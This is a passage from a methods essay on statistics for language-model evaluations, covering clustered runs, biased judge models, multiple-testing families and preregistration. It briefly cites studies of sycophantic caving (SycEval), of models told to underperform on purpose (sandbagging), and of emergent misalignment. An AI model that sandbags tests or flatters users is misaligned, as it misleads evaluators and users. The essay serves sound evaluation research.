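The simplest remedy is to calculate each scenario's unsafe rate under each prompt and treat the 100 rates per prompt as 100 observations. Lin (2026) notes in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* that when every scenario has the same number of runs, this is mathematically equivalent to more elaborate models. It restores the stated error rate, but it also shows how little the experiment can detect. If prompt B raises the unsafe rate from 10% to 15%, the test has about a 46% chance of detecting the increase at an alpha of 0.05 and about a 17% chance at 0.005.

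Pairing recovers much of that power. The team runs the same 100 scenarios with both prompts, subtracts one rate from the other for each scenario, and tests whether the differences average zero. A scenario with a high rate under both prompts then adds little noise. If the rates under the two prompts have a correlation of 0.8 across scenarios, the standard error falls by almost half, and power rises to about 93% at 0.05 and 75% at 0.005. The team also needs to write only half as many scenarios.

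The analysis must also account for the pairing. In the same design, a test that treated all 4,000 runs as independent would still give false positives about 16% of the time at a threshold of 0.05 and 4% at 0.005. If every scenario instead had the same rate under both prompts, that test would be too conservative, with false positive rates of about 2% and 0.1%.

Clustered standard errors let the team keep the individual runs. The formula starts with the usual variance and adds a term for every pair of runs from the same scenario. The term is positive when both runs fall on the same side of the average. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies the formula to reading tests with several questions about one passage and to maths tests that translate one question into many languages. The paper describes a sliding scale from perfectly correlated answers, where each cluster counts as one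 observation, to uncorrelated answers, where the formula gives the ordinary standard error.

A mixed model assumes that each scenario shifts the outcome by its own random amount and estimates how much those shifts vary. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that such a model gives the same covariance within clusters as Miller's formula if every pair of questions in a cluster is equally correlated. A bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data, also needs to account for clusters, so *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, draws whole clusters.

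All these methods need enough clusters. Lin warns that ordinary clustered standard errors can be too small when there are fewer than about 20 clusters, and recommends checking them against corrected versions. With fewer than five models, he would treat any result about models in general as essentially descriptive.

### The claim determines the unit

Scenarios are the right unit for a claim about how two particular prompts affect one model. Other claims need other units.

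| Claim | Independent unit |
|---|---|
| Prompt B is worse than prompt A in exactly these 100 scenarios | A run |
| Prompt B is worse than prompt A in scenarios of this kind | A scenario |
| Threatening prompts are worse than polite ones | A prompt wording, as well as a scenario |
| Training method B produces less safe models than method A | A training run |
| Models in general behave this way | A model |

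If the team limits its claim to the scenarios it wrote, it can count its runs as independent within each scenario. That claim may be all a developer needs when checking a new version against a fixed set of tests, but most readers will want to know about scenarios the team didn't write.

When a test compares training methods, even a very small correlation between runs of the same model can greatly increase the false positive rate. Suppose models trained in the same way have an average unsafe rate of 10%, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points between models. The correlation between two runs of one model is then only about 0.004, but if a team runs one model from each method 10,000 times, the design effect is 45. If the methods don't differ, treating the runs as independent still gives a significant result 77% of the time at a threshold of 0.05 and 68% of the time at 0.005. The two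 models do differ, but so would two models trained by the same method. With only one model per method, no statistical adjustment can separate the effect of the method from this ordinary variation between models.

Lin calls the mistake pseudoreplication, a term from biology. He compares it to asking one person to read 40 sentences and then analysing the answers as if they came from 40 people. Models from one developer may also share training data, so ten of them could provide less information about models in general than ten unrelated ones.

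### Why small thresholds are harder to honour

A threshold of 0.005 depends on the far tail of the null distribution, which is the distribution of results expected when the null hypothesis is true. If the assumed shape of that distribution is slightly wrong, the test's actual error rate can differ from 0.005 by a large proportion.

If a team compares two training methods with five models each, it might use cut-offs of 1.96 standard errors for a threshold of 0.05 and 2.81 for 0.005. These cut-offs ignore the uncertainty in estimating the variation between models from only ten of them. The false positive rate is then about 8.6% at the 0.05 threshold, or 1.7 times the stated rate. At 0.005 it is 2.3%, or 4.6 times the stated rate, and at 0.0001 it is 46 times the stated rate. A t-test corrects for this by raising the first two cut-offs to 2.31 and 3.83, but it assumes that the models' rates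 roughly follow a bell curve. That assumption matters most in the tail, and ten models are too few to check it.

Goyal and Ray (2026) met this problem in a carefully designed study, *Mind the Cap*, of how limits on output length affect models that solve maths problems in German, Thai and Swahili. They had 250 problems with eight samples each, and their bootstrap resampled whole problems, keeping each problem's eight samples together. They planned six tests and corrected for that number, so their strictest threshold was 0.05 / 6, or 0.00833. When they checked the method, it produced slightly too many false positives at thresholds that small, so they decided in advance to multiply every p-value by 1.3.

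Even with p-values multiplied by a safety factor of 1.3, the simulated false positive rate was 0.00917, a little above the target of 0.00833. Applying the factor amounts to testing at 0.0064, so the error rate was about 1.4 times the level actually used. The simulation's standard error was 0.0012, so the true rate could be on target or somewhat further above it. Goyal and Ray therefore describe the factor as a safeguard and do not claim to have verified the error rate. The factor made no difference in their later confirmation experiment, because the largest of the six p-values was 0.0003.

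Checking a stricter threshold also takes more computing. To estimate a false positive rate of 5% with a standard error one-tenth as large, a researcher needs about 1,900 simulated studies, and for a rate of 0.5%, about 19,900. The bootstrap has a similar limitation, since only about five of 1,000 resamples lie beyond a threshold of 0.005.

### Tests that are too cautious

Some tests miss their stated rate in the other direction. Arawjo simulated common tests on small evaluations, using both artificial scores and real benchmark results, to choose the default methods for a software package called evalstats. On the artificial data, with a stated alpha of 0.05 and no true difference, the false positive rates included these:

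| Test | Type of outcome | 20 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact McNemar | Yes or no | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| Mid-p McNemar | Yes or no | 0.9% | 3.2% |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank | Continuous score | 4.8% | 5.1% |
| Ordinary bootstrap | Continuous score | 7.0% | 5.5% |

McNemar's test compares two conditions on the same items. It uses only the items whose outcomes differ between conditions and tests whether those disagreements split evenly between the two directions. If two prompts produce only five disagreements, the smallest possible exact two-sided p-value is 2 / 2^5, or 0.063, which occurs when all five go in the same direction. Reaching 0.05 takes at least six disagreements, and 0.005 takes at least nine. A team with 20 scenarios and a fairly rare behaviour may never get nine, so a stricter threshold could make a positive finding impossible before the experiment begins.

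The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed result, which lowers those minimums to five and eight. In the simulations, it raised average power from 28% to 33%, and its average error rate stayed below the stated rate. Arawjo recommends the mid-p version for yes-or-no outcomes and the Wilcoxon test, which ranks the differences, for scores. He advises against bootstrap confidence intervals with fewer than 100 items. The simulations used an alpha of 0.05, so they don't establish how well the same tests keep to 0.005.

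### When a model does the scoring

Researchers often use a second language model, called a judge, to decide whether an answer is unsafe. Many compare the judge's scores with human scores on a sample of answers, report that the two agree, and then run their significance tests on the judge's scores alone. Arawjo found that good agreement does not guarantee that these tests keep their stated error rate.

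A judge can be accurate overall but make more mistakes under one prompt than under another. Suppose two prompts each produce unsafe actions in 10% of runs, and the judge flags all of these runs. It also wrongly flags 2% of the safe runs under prompt A and 5% under prompt B, perhaps because prompt B leads to longer answers. The measured rates are then 11.8% and 14.5%. The judge's agreement with the correct labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance), is about 0.85, which researchers conventionally call "almost perfect". But with 2,000 independent runs per prompt, the false difference is significant 71% of the time at 0.05 and 39% of the time at 0.005. With 10,000 runs per prompt, it is almost certain to be significant at either threshold.

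In Arawjo's simulations, a judge with a kappa of 0.81 could still produce false positives about 37% of the time at a stated alpha of 0.05. For ratings on a five-point scale, the risk was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. One likely reason is that heavy noise in a judge's ratings obscures the false difference its bias creates, and that difference is easier to detect when there is less noise.

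Arawjo also gives an example with real data, 860 essays on four topics by students learning English. Six language models scored the essays. On a random sample, their averaged scores had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with the averaged scores of two trained people. A test on the models' scores found a difference between topics with p = 0.00019. When Arawjo used the people's scores for all the essays, p was 0.47. The spurious result would easily have passed a threshold of 0.005.

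Arawjo's remedy is prediction-powered inference, an existing method that he extends to more kinds of test. People score a random sample of the answers from each condition. The gap between their scores and the judge's estimates the judge's error in that condition. The method subtracts this estimate and widens the standard error to reflect its uncertainty. With 30 human scores per topic, the corrected p-value for the essays was 0.31. Across 300 random selections of essays for people to score, the corrected test rejected the null hypothesis 5.0% of the time at a stated error rate of 0.05.

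The correction reduces the apparent amount of data. If N is the number of answers the judge scores in a condition, n the number people also score, and r the correlation between the two sets of scores, the answers are worth about

n / (1 − r²(1 − n/N))

human scores. For the judge in the two-prompt example, r² is about 0.73. If people check 200 of the 2,000 runs under each prompt, the 2,000 are worth roughly 590 human-scored runs. The sample must be random, and the team can't also use it to improve the judge. Repeated runs would reduce this number further, and evalstats can't yet combine the judge correction with data from repeated runs.

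### When the answers hardly vary

Language models sometimes give the same answer almost every time, which can leave a planned test without a result. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, asked two models about a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. The models estimated who was the doctor before and after learning that one of the two had performed surgery. They also estimated how often doctors and nurses perform surgery, so the researchers could check the answers against Bayes' rule.

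In 99 to 100% of trials, the models put the chance of a nurse performing surgery at exactly 0%. Dividing by that zero made the likelihood ratios infinite. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave these estimates first, all 210 of its final probabilities were exactly 1. A t-test divides the difference between two group means by a standard error based on the variation within the groups, so it is undefined if neither group varies.

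Vitali and Banaji preregistered t-tests but used rank tests in the main text and explained why. They report the t-tests in a supplement and say that both analyses led to the same conclusions, so the switch did no harm here. However, a rank test is used to check whether answers in one condition tend to be higher, which is different from checking whether the averages differ. A small pilot would have exposed the problem and let them name a substitute test in the plan.

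Constant answers cause a similar problem for a claim of safety. Suppose a model takes no unsafe action in 20 runs of each of 100 scenarios. The usual standard error is zero, which would imply perfect certainty. If all 2,000 runs were independent, they would rule out an unsafe rate above about 0.15% at an alpha of 0.05. But if some scenarios always trigger unsafe behaviour and the rest never do, repeat runs add no information and there are only 100 independent observations. Those can rule out only that more than about 3% of scenarios like the ones sampled trigger unsafe behaviour, or more than about 5% at an alpha of 0.005.

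### How much error a stricter alpha absorbs

Supporters of 0.005 can reply that a margin for error is most useful when researchers can't fully trust their tests. How well this reply works depends on how faulty the test is, as the naive test for separate sets of scenarios illustrates.

| Design effect | ρ with 20 samples per scenario | True rate at a stated 0.05 | True rate at a stated 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
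| 1 | 0 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 1.5 | 0.03 | 11% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 17% | 4.7% |
| 3 | 0.11 | 26% | 11% |
| 6.7 | 0.30 | 45% | 28% |

A team that states a threshold of 0.005 keeps its true false positive rate below 5% as long as the design effect is no more than about 2.05, which means that the calculated standard error is up to 30% too small. The true rate therefore stays below 5% with the slight excess that Goyal and Ray found. It also stayed below 5% for the team that used the wrong cut-offs with five models per method, whose true rate at a stated 0.005 was 2.3%. The same mistake multiplies the error rate by more at a smaller threshold, but the resulting rate can still be below 5%.

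If a team does 20 runs per scenario and treats them as independent, an alpha of 0.005 keeps the actual false positive rate below 5% only when ρ, the correlation between runs of the same scenario, is below about 0.055. Arawjo measured a ρ of 0.75 on benchmarks. Even at a ρ of 0.3, the false positive rate at 0.005 is 28%, whereas averaging the runs within each scenario and testing at 0.05 brings it down to about 5%. A lower alpha helps even less with a biased judge, because a team that collects more runs to preserve its power at 0.005 also becomes more likely to get a significant result from the judge's bias.

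## Which tests form a family, and how to correct for their number

Even when every test keeps its stated error rate, the chance of at least one false positive grows with the number of tests. In the earlier example of 20 useless prompt variants, that chance was 64% at an alpha of 0.05 and 10% at 0.005. The stricter threshold only delays the problem, since the chance passes one half at 14 independent tests with an alpha of 0.05 and at 139 with 0.005.

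Researchers can correct for multiple testing by making the significance threshold depend on the number of tests. They then have to decide which tests to count together as a "family". For example, a study that compares two prompts on four models and five behaviours contains 20 tests, which researchers could treat as one family of 20, four families of five (one per model), or 20 separate questions. This decision can affect whether a result counts as significant as much as the choice between thresholds of 0.05 and 0.005.

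### Three corrections, step by step

Suppose the team compares its two prompts on five behaviours and gets p-values of 0.002, 0.012, 0.017, 0.035 and 0.30. Without a correction, four of the five are significant at 0.05.

With m tests, the Bonferroni threshold is α/m, here 0.05 / 5 = 0.01, and only the first result passes. This keeps the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive in the family, at or below alpha. It works because the probability that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, here at most 5 × 0.01 = 0.05. The guarantee holds however the tests are related, which is useful when the same runs supply several outcomes. But if the outcomes rise and fall together, Bonferroni is stricter than necessary. For example, five tests that always agreed would have a family-wise error rate of only 1%.

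Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee and never rejects fewer hypotheses. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of models that edit computer code, sets out the steps:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), and in general the kth with α/(m − k + 1).
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. Reject every hypothesis before that point and none from there on.

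Even though the later thresholds are looser, the chance of any false positive is still at most α. If t of the m null hypotheses are true, the procedure can reject at most the m − t false ones before it first rejects a true one. At least t hypotheses then remain, so the threshold is at most α/t. A false positive therefore requires at least one of the t true null hypotheses to have a p-value of α/t or less, and the chance of that is at most t × α/t = α.

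The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure also sorts the p-values, but it compares the kth smallest with kα/m. It finds the largest p-value at or below its own threshold, then rejects the corresponding hypothesis and every hypothesis with a smaller p-value, even if some of those smaller p-values are above their own thresholds.

| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
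|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.01: reject | 0.01: reject | 0.01: reject |
| 0.012 | 0.01: keep | 0.0125: reject | 0.02: reject |
| 0.017 | 0.01: keep | 0.0167: keep | 0.03: reject |
| 0.035 | 0.01: keep | (already stopped) | 0.04: reject |
| 0.30 | 0.01: keep | (already stopped) | 0.05: keep |

("Keep" means that the test does not reject the null hypothesis.)

Benjamini-Hochberg rejects more hypotheses because its guarantee is weaker than a limit on the chance of any false positive. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected proportion of false positives among the rejections, when the tests are independent or positively related in certain ways. If no effect is real, every rejection is false, so the procedure also keeps the chance of any false positive at or below alpha. When some effects are real, it allows a few false positives among the rejections.

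The Benjamini-Hochberg correction suits a study whose conclusion depends on many results together. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) built 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of a statement in order of desirability. They had 16 model configurations choose between each version and 30 other statements, then tested for each ladder whether a version's position helped predict a model's choices. About 95% of the ladders passed after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction at 0.05 for each model, which allows at most about five false positives per hundred ladders on average. A few false positives would barely affect the overall finding, because nobody draws a conclusion from any single ladder. A Bonferroni correction would have set a threshold of 0.0005, but the p-values came from 200 random shuffles of the data and so moved in steps of 0.005, which is far too coarse to apply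 that threshold.

### What a correction costs

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, calculated the effect of correcting for 40 comparisons on a public leaderboard, which covered every pairing of five models on four benchmarks. Bonferroni raises the cut-off from 1.96 to 3.23 standard errors, so each comparison needs about 2.11 times as many questions to keep 80% power. The correction increased the number of comparisons with too few questions to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power from 11 to 14. Holm's procedure never needs more data than Bonferroni, so 2.11 is an upper limit for it.

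For the two prompts, a factor of 2.11 raises the requirement from 683 runs each to about 1,440. If the team stays at 683, its power to detect a five-point difference falls from 80% to about 34%. As the number of tests grows, the required sample rises steeply at first and then slowly. Bonferroni multiplies it by 1.70 for 10 tests, 2.11 for 40, 2.38 for 100 and 3.06 for 1,000. A team with inexpensive runs can therefore correct for a very large family, but a team that must train a new model for each observation may struggle to correct for ten tests.

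Leaving tests out of the family can increase power more than switching to a better procedure. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026) compared corrections for experiments that measure a few success metrics, which decide whether to launch a change, and several guardrail metrics, which detect damage. With every metric in one family, Holm's procedure gained only 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points of power over Bonferroni. With only the success metrics in the family, it gained about 4.5. Holm's thresholds loosen only as hypotheses are rejected. If an experiment has two success metrics and eight guardrail metrics that show no effect, the thresholds for the success metrics are α/10 and α/9, compared with α/2 and α if they form their own family.

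### One result under three families

Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, report a result that survives or fails correction depending on which tests are counted in the family. They audited SycEval, a benchmark that measures how often a model changes its answer when a user objects. Its developers had reported that models give in more often when the objection comes before the model's answer than when it comes after. Gupta and colleagues noticed that only the earlier objection named a specific answer at two of the benchmark's four levels of pressure. Naming an answer had its own effect of between 14.1 and 49.5 percentage points. When both objections named one, the timing effect reversed in three of five model conditions.

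The disputed result comes from a second experiment, about the instruction to reply with a single letter. Gupta and colleagues moved this instruction from the user's objection to the original question. On the 36 questions that both models had answered correctly, caving rose by 19.0 points for Qwen2.5-3B and fell by 7.8 points for Qwen3-4B. They sampled each answer 20 times, averaged the samples for each question, and tested whether the two models' changes differed. The difference, called the interaction, was 26.8 points (p = 0.0059).

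| Family and procedure | Number of tests | Rank of the interaction | Threshold | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction, alpha 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | Yes |
| No correction, alpha 0.005 | 1 | 1 | 0.005 | No |
| Primary hypotheses, Holm | 6 | 4 | 0.0167 | Yes |
| Position experiment, Holm | 13 | 2 | 0.0042 | No |
| Every listed contrast, Holm | 41 | 18 | 0.0021 | No |
| Every listed contrast, Benjamini-Hochberg | 41 | 18 | 0.022 | Yes |

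(Gupta and colleagues report the three Holm results. The Benjamini-Hochberg threshold is 18/41 × 0.05. All corrected thresholds use an alpha of 0.05.)

Whether the interaction survives Holm's correction here depends on how many tests in the family have larger p-values. Stronger results make no difference, because each one adds a test to the family but also a rejection before the interaction is tested. With a p-value of 0.0059, the interaction survives if at most seven tests have larger p-values, because 0.05/8 is 0.0063 and 0.05/9 is 0.0056. The family of 6 has two such tests, the family of 13 has eleven and the family of 41 has 23, so the interaction survives only in the family of 6.

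Under Benjamini-Hochberg, stronger results in a family make it easier for a weaker one to pass. In the family of 13, the interaction would have a threshold of 0.0077 and pass narrowly. Adding 28 more contrasts, mostly about naming and timing, would raise its threshold to 0.022, even though those contrasts provide no evidence on where an instruction should go. The procedure would then reject at least 20 of the 41 null hypotheses, with about one false positive among them on average. That average gives little assurance about the interaction in particular, which is among the three weakest of those 20 results.

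The main naming results don't depend on which tests are included in the family. All 17 contrasts that survive the Holm correction in the family of 41 have p-values of 0.0002 or less. Sixteen would still survive with an alpha of 0.005, and the seventeenth is right at its threshold. The list of 41 appears to omit one contrast, a check on the wording of Llama-3.1-8B's prompt (p = 0.0021), but including it would not change any conclusion about the interaction.

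### Testing the case for the small family

Gupta and colleagues use the family of six. They argue that a correction should cover independent tests of separate claims, and that it should not penalise a hypothesis for being replicated or group diagnostic controls with the main results.

The point about replication matters little in this case. The naming experiment ran twice on Qwen3-4B, and the second run produced three more very small p-values. Under Holm's procedure, these do not make the interaction's threshold stricter. The interaction fails to reach significance in the larger families because they include many weaker results, most of them controls and checks on wording.

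Leaving out controls is easier to defend. One control removed three exclamation marks from a prompt, and its result would be unlikely to make a headline. But Gupta and colleagues emphasize another control, which compares an instruction in the question with no instruction. They describe its result on Llama-3.1-8B as the strongest effect in the position experiment, and they point out that the effect has the opposite sign on Qwen3-4B. Since they give this control so much attention when it is significant, it could arguably have been a headline finding from the start.

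The family of six also omits two tests that could reasonably belong to it. It is supposed to contain one primary test per model for each of the two problems, but it includes the timing comparison for only four of the five model conditions. The missing comparison, on Qwen3-4B's free-form answers, was not significant. Gupta and colleagues also leave out a free-form version of the position experiment, which they count as a replication and report without correction (p = 0.0475). This version supports the broad claim that the effect of moving an instruction depends on the model. However, it compares a different pair of models, and it found no effect on Qwen3-4B, whose caving had fallen by 7.8 points in the multiple-choice test.

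With both tests added, the family has eight members. The interaction remains significant at a threshold of 0.01. The free-form version does not, and neither does the timing reversal on Qwen2.5-3B, whose p-value of 0.0162 now exceeds its threshold of 0.0125. Both remaining reversals come from Llama-3.1-8B, so the evidence that timing works in the opposite direction would rest on a single model.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the grouping is a judgement call and that it changes whether the interaction is significant. They do not report choosing it before they saw the results. They print all three versions, so readers can apply their own rule. Benjamin and colleagues would call p = 0.0059 suggestive however the tests are grouped, which seems fair. The bound on Bayes factors given earlier implies that the data are at most about 12 times as probable if the effect exists as if it does not.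 A new experiment with this one comparison registered in advance would be more informative than further argument about the family.

### Where to draw the boundary

One principled rule is to treat tests as a family if a researcher could have picked the best result from among them. Nadaf (2026) uses this rule in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, a study of why training a model on narrow bad advice can make it misbehave on unrelated questions. Nadaf does not correct the test of a hypothesis fixed in advance.

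A family includes every test that a team would have presented as its main result if it had come out well, because the smallest of 20 p-values is much more likely to fall below 0.05 than one p-value chosen beforehand. If a team tries 20 variants of a prompt and publishes the best, the family has 20 members even if the paper mentions only one. The family has one member if the team instead names one comparison in advance and runs 19 background checks that it would never have presented that way.

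However, the rule gives two answers for the sycophancy audit. The position experiment covered three models on multiple-choice questions, which makes three pairs, and the paper lists four contrasts for each model. If any contrast between any two models could have become the headline result, there were 12 candidates, and the interaction fails the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0042. If only the position contrast was ever a candidate, there were three, and the interaction passes at 0.0167. The right answer depends on what the researchers would have done if the results had been different, which outsiders can't know without a dated plan. A plan also helps only if the researchers follow it. An earlier revision of *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) corrected for 16 tests, although the registration named a family of five.

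Other researchers define a family by the content of its hypotheses. Cacioli (2026), in *Repetition Without Exclusivity*, applies no correction across four preregistered hypotheses because each is a distinct theoretical prediction with its own control comparison. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), a study of systems that look up documents before answering, uses Holm's procedure within groups of related tests. It rejects correcting across groups because their hypotheses are logically independent and a wider correction would cause more false negatives.

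The independence of tests is a poor reason not to correct for their number, because independence can make a false positive more likely. When no effect is real, four independent tests at 0.05 have a 19% chance of at least one false positive, compared with 5% for four tests that always agree.

A better defence is that readers ask a separate question about each prediction. If a prediction is wrong, a test at 0.05 has a 5% chance of supporting it, whatever else is in the paper. Nobody would expect a correction if the same four tests appeared in four papers. The false positive share also depends on alpha, power and the proportion of true null hypotheses, but not on the number of tests per paper. So if researchers report every test, a field with ten tests per paper has the same share of false findings as a field with one. The defence fails when researchers treat success on any one prediction as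 success for the whole theory.

Cacioli's study shows how much can depend on this choice. He trained 45 small language models on transcripts of speech to children, five for each of nine combinations of model size and training length. Children tend to assume that a new word refers to an object they can't already name. He tested whether the models did something similar and found that they tended to repeat a familiar word instead. The largest of the nine p-values for this main result was 2.4 × 10^-13, which would remain significant after any correction.

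A second hypothesis, about how the models handled invented words, gave p = 0.0312 in all nine combinations. That is 1/32, the smallest one-sided p-value that the test he used can produce from five pairs of results. Correcting for four hypotheses would have lowered the threshold to 0.0125, which no data from five training runs per combination could meet. An alpha of 0.005 would have required at least eight.

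*EnvOS* (2026), which evaluates agents that operate computers, reports results under two definitions of a family. It analyses each block of the study separately and also applies Holm's procedure across the whole paper. It labels any result that passes only the separate analysis.

*EnvOS* also contains a good argument against relying on the wider family alone. In some of its comparisons, two conditions disagree on eight tasks and all eight favour the same condition, which gives p = 0.0078. This result is not significant if it has the smallest p-value in the family, because the first threshold is 0.0042. It is significant if six other tests have already rejected their null hypotheses, because the threshold has then risen to 0.0083. Correcting across the wider family is a reasonable way to limit errors in a whole paper, but it is a strange way to judge one claim, because the verdict depends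 on whether other experiments succeeded even when the evidence for the claim is the same.

### Claims that need any success and claims that need all

The wording of a claim can determine whether it needs a correction. If the team says that prompt B makes at least one of five behaviours worse, a single false positive is enough for them to wrongly accept the claim. The five tests behind this any-of claim therefore need a correction.

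The team can claim that prompt B makes all five behaviours worse only if every test succeeds. If one behaviour does not actually get worse, the team can wrongly confirm the claim only if the test of that behaviour gives a false positive, which has a probability of at most alpha. The claim therefore needs no correction for the number of tests, and its p-value is the largest of the five. Equivalence tests need no correction for the same reason.

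The rule does not allow looser thresholds either. Esarey's proposal to test two predictions at about 0.07 each assumes that both null hypotheses are true if the theory is wrong. If one prediction could hold for some other reason, the chance of wrongly confirming the theory could be close to 7%, the false positive rate of the other test.

All-of claims, which require every test to succeed, lose power instead. If nine effects are real and each independent test has 80% power, all nine tests succeed only 13% of the time. For an 80% chance that all nine succeed, each test needs about 97.5% power. Cacioli required each of his hypotheses to hold in all nine combinations. One hypothesis was that more than half of the test items would show an effect that grew with every repetition of a word. Eight combinations met this threshold, but the ninth reached only 48%, so he reported partial confirmation.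 The average trend was in the predicted direction and significant in all nine.

His invented-word result also shows that the strength of the evidence depends on the claim being tested. The p-value is 0.0312 for the claim that the effect appears in every combination. Nine such results in the same direction are much stronger evidence that the effect appears at all.

An any-of claim and an all-of claim lead to opposite verdicts on the results of *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (Panossian, 2026). Panossian had two language models turn the same psychological theories into programs, with each theory written either as explicit instructions or as connected prose, to test whether explicit instructions made the two models' programs more alike. One of the study's 20 significance tests passed the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0025. That would have been enough to support the any-of claim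 that the format makes a difference on at least one measure, with a family-wise error rate of no more than 5%.

But Panossian had registered an all-of claim. It required 27 criteria to hold for two hypotheses under two methods of analysis. Only 19 of those 108 checks passed, so the registered verdict was "not supported". The single success was also fragile, since the same comparison under the other method gave p = 0.028 and an estimated effect about ten times smaller. An all-of rule with 108 conditions would be hard to satisfy even if the theory were largely right, so one or two failures would have meant little, but 89 are harder to dismiss.

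In safety testing, how to correct for the number of tests depends on both the form of the claim and the choice of null hypothesis. Suppose a developer tests a model for ten hazards.

| What the developer's tests are meant to show | Null hypothesis of each test | Correction for ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| The model is safe from all ten hazards | This hazard is at or above its limit | None |
| The model has at least one of the ten hazards | This hazard is absent | Divide alpha by ten |

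The developer has to reject all ten null hypotheses to claim safety, so each test can use the full alpha. One rejection is enough to claim danger, so correcting for the number of tests limits false alarms. The correction also makes real hazards easier to miss, because dividing 0.05 by ten reduces each test's power as much as adopting an alpha of 0.005 would. OpenAI's correction in its biological-threat trial had the same kind of effect. If a missed hazard is much worse than a false alarm, evaluators should test each hazard at 0.05 or higher, accept some false alarms, and repeat any test that raises an alarm.

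### Correcting a threshold that is already strict

An alpha of 0.005 is the Bonferroni threshold for ten tests at an overall alpha of 0.05. A study that runs ten independent tests at 0.005 has a 4.9% chance of at least one false positive when no effect is real. If a researcher adopts 0.005 and then divides it by ten again, each test uses a threshold of 0.0005, and keeping 80% power takes about 1,625 runs per prompt, compared with 1,158 at 0.005 and 683 at 0.05.

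Whether to divide the 0.005 threshold by ten when running ten tests depends on how many claims the team is making. If the tests address ten separate predictions and the team reports all of them, each claim already meets the 0.005 standard, and Benjamin and colleagues' argument doesn't require another division. If the team will announce whichever of ten prompts does best, it is making a single claim that at least one prompt has an effect. With each prompt tested at 0.005, that claim has a 4.9% chance of succeeding when no prompt has an effect, so it meets only the old 0.05 standard. To meet the 0.005 standard, the team has to test each prompt at 0.0005.

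Among the five behaviours from the start of this section, the result with p = 0.002 is significant at 0.005 without a correction. With any of the three corrections at the same alpha, nothing is significant, because the threshold for the smallest p-value is 0.001. The team can claim an effect on that behaviour by the 0.005 standard only if it singled out the behaviour before seeing the results.

Researchers can also combine protections without noticing how strict the result is. *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether models told to underperform score worse than random guessing. It examined 12 combinations of model and subject and divided an alpha of 0.01 by 12, giving a threshold of about 0.00083. It then also required at least three of the 12 combinations to pass.

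If the 12 tests were independent and no effect existed, three or more would pass at the corrected alpha about once in eight million studies, which is stricter than the five-sigma rule in particle physics. Requiring three successes already provided most of the protection. With an uncorrected alpha of 0.01, a false positive would have occurred about once in 5,000 studies, and with 0.05 about once in 50. Correcting alpha could have hidden a moderate effect, but it made no difference here. The lowest score was 15.6%, above the 10% expected from guessing, so no threshold could have produced a positive result.

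## Fixing the threshold and the analysis before the data

Readers can correct for multiple tests only if they know how many were run. Vaccaro describes a researcher who tries fifteen versions of a prompt before settling on one. Readers who see only that version can't correct for the other fourteen. If none of the versions has an effect and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one comes out significant is 54% at an alpha of 0.05 and 7% at 0.005.

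At a threshold of 0.005, a false discovery becomes more likely than not after 139 tries. Running that many with human participants could take years. But Horton, Filippas and Manning, who use language models as simulated economic agents, estimate that one experiment costs $1 and takes 30 seconds. At that rate, 139 tries would cost $139 and take a little over an hour. Preregistration is meant to limit the number of tries directly, by having researchers commit to one analysis before they have the data.

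### How many versions of a study there are

Vaccaro lists 31 choices, in seven groups, that researchers can change until a study of a model gives the result they want. They include the version of the model, the wording of the prompt, the number of tokens each condition may use, and whether to retry, drop or score a refused request. Five choices with two options each allow 32 versions of a study. Versions that reanalyse the same runs tend to give similar results, so 32 of them produce fewer false positives than 32 separate experiments would. But changing the prompt or model produces new data each time.

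Researchers can do this without meaning to. A researcher might change the rule for handling refusals because the first result looked odd, but would have kept the rule if the result had looked right. This in effect gives the hypothesis a second chance to reach significance.

To show how much the choices can matter, Vaccaro tested models for anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates towards it. She combined nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, for a total of 2,430 versions of the experiment. On her index, zero means no anchoring, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The results ran from below zero, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. Someone who wanted to report "consistent" anchoring across three models could choose from 84 trios.

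If anchoring existed in none of the 2,430 versions, about 122 of them would still reach significance at 0.05 and about 12 at 0.005. But chance may explain little of the spread that Vaccaro found, because models and questions can really differ. She takes no position on whether models show anchoring in general. If the differences are real, a stricter alpha won't stop researchers from presenting an effect that exists only for one model and one wording as a fact about language models in general. With enough runs, such an effect will pass any threshold.

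### The objection that experiments are too cheap

Vaccaro proposes a preregistration template for experiments on AI agents. Researchers record the model's exact version and settings and the full text of every prompt. They name the primary outcome, the test and the significance threshold, and say how they will treat refused or malformed answers. If another model scores the answers, they record its version and prompt too. Anyone who plans to check a result across several prompts or models must list them all beforehand and report every one. Researchers also disclose how many prompts and models they tried in pilot tests, and confirm that they have not begun collecting data.

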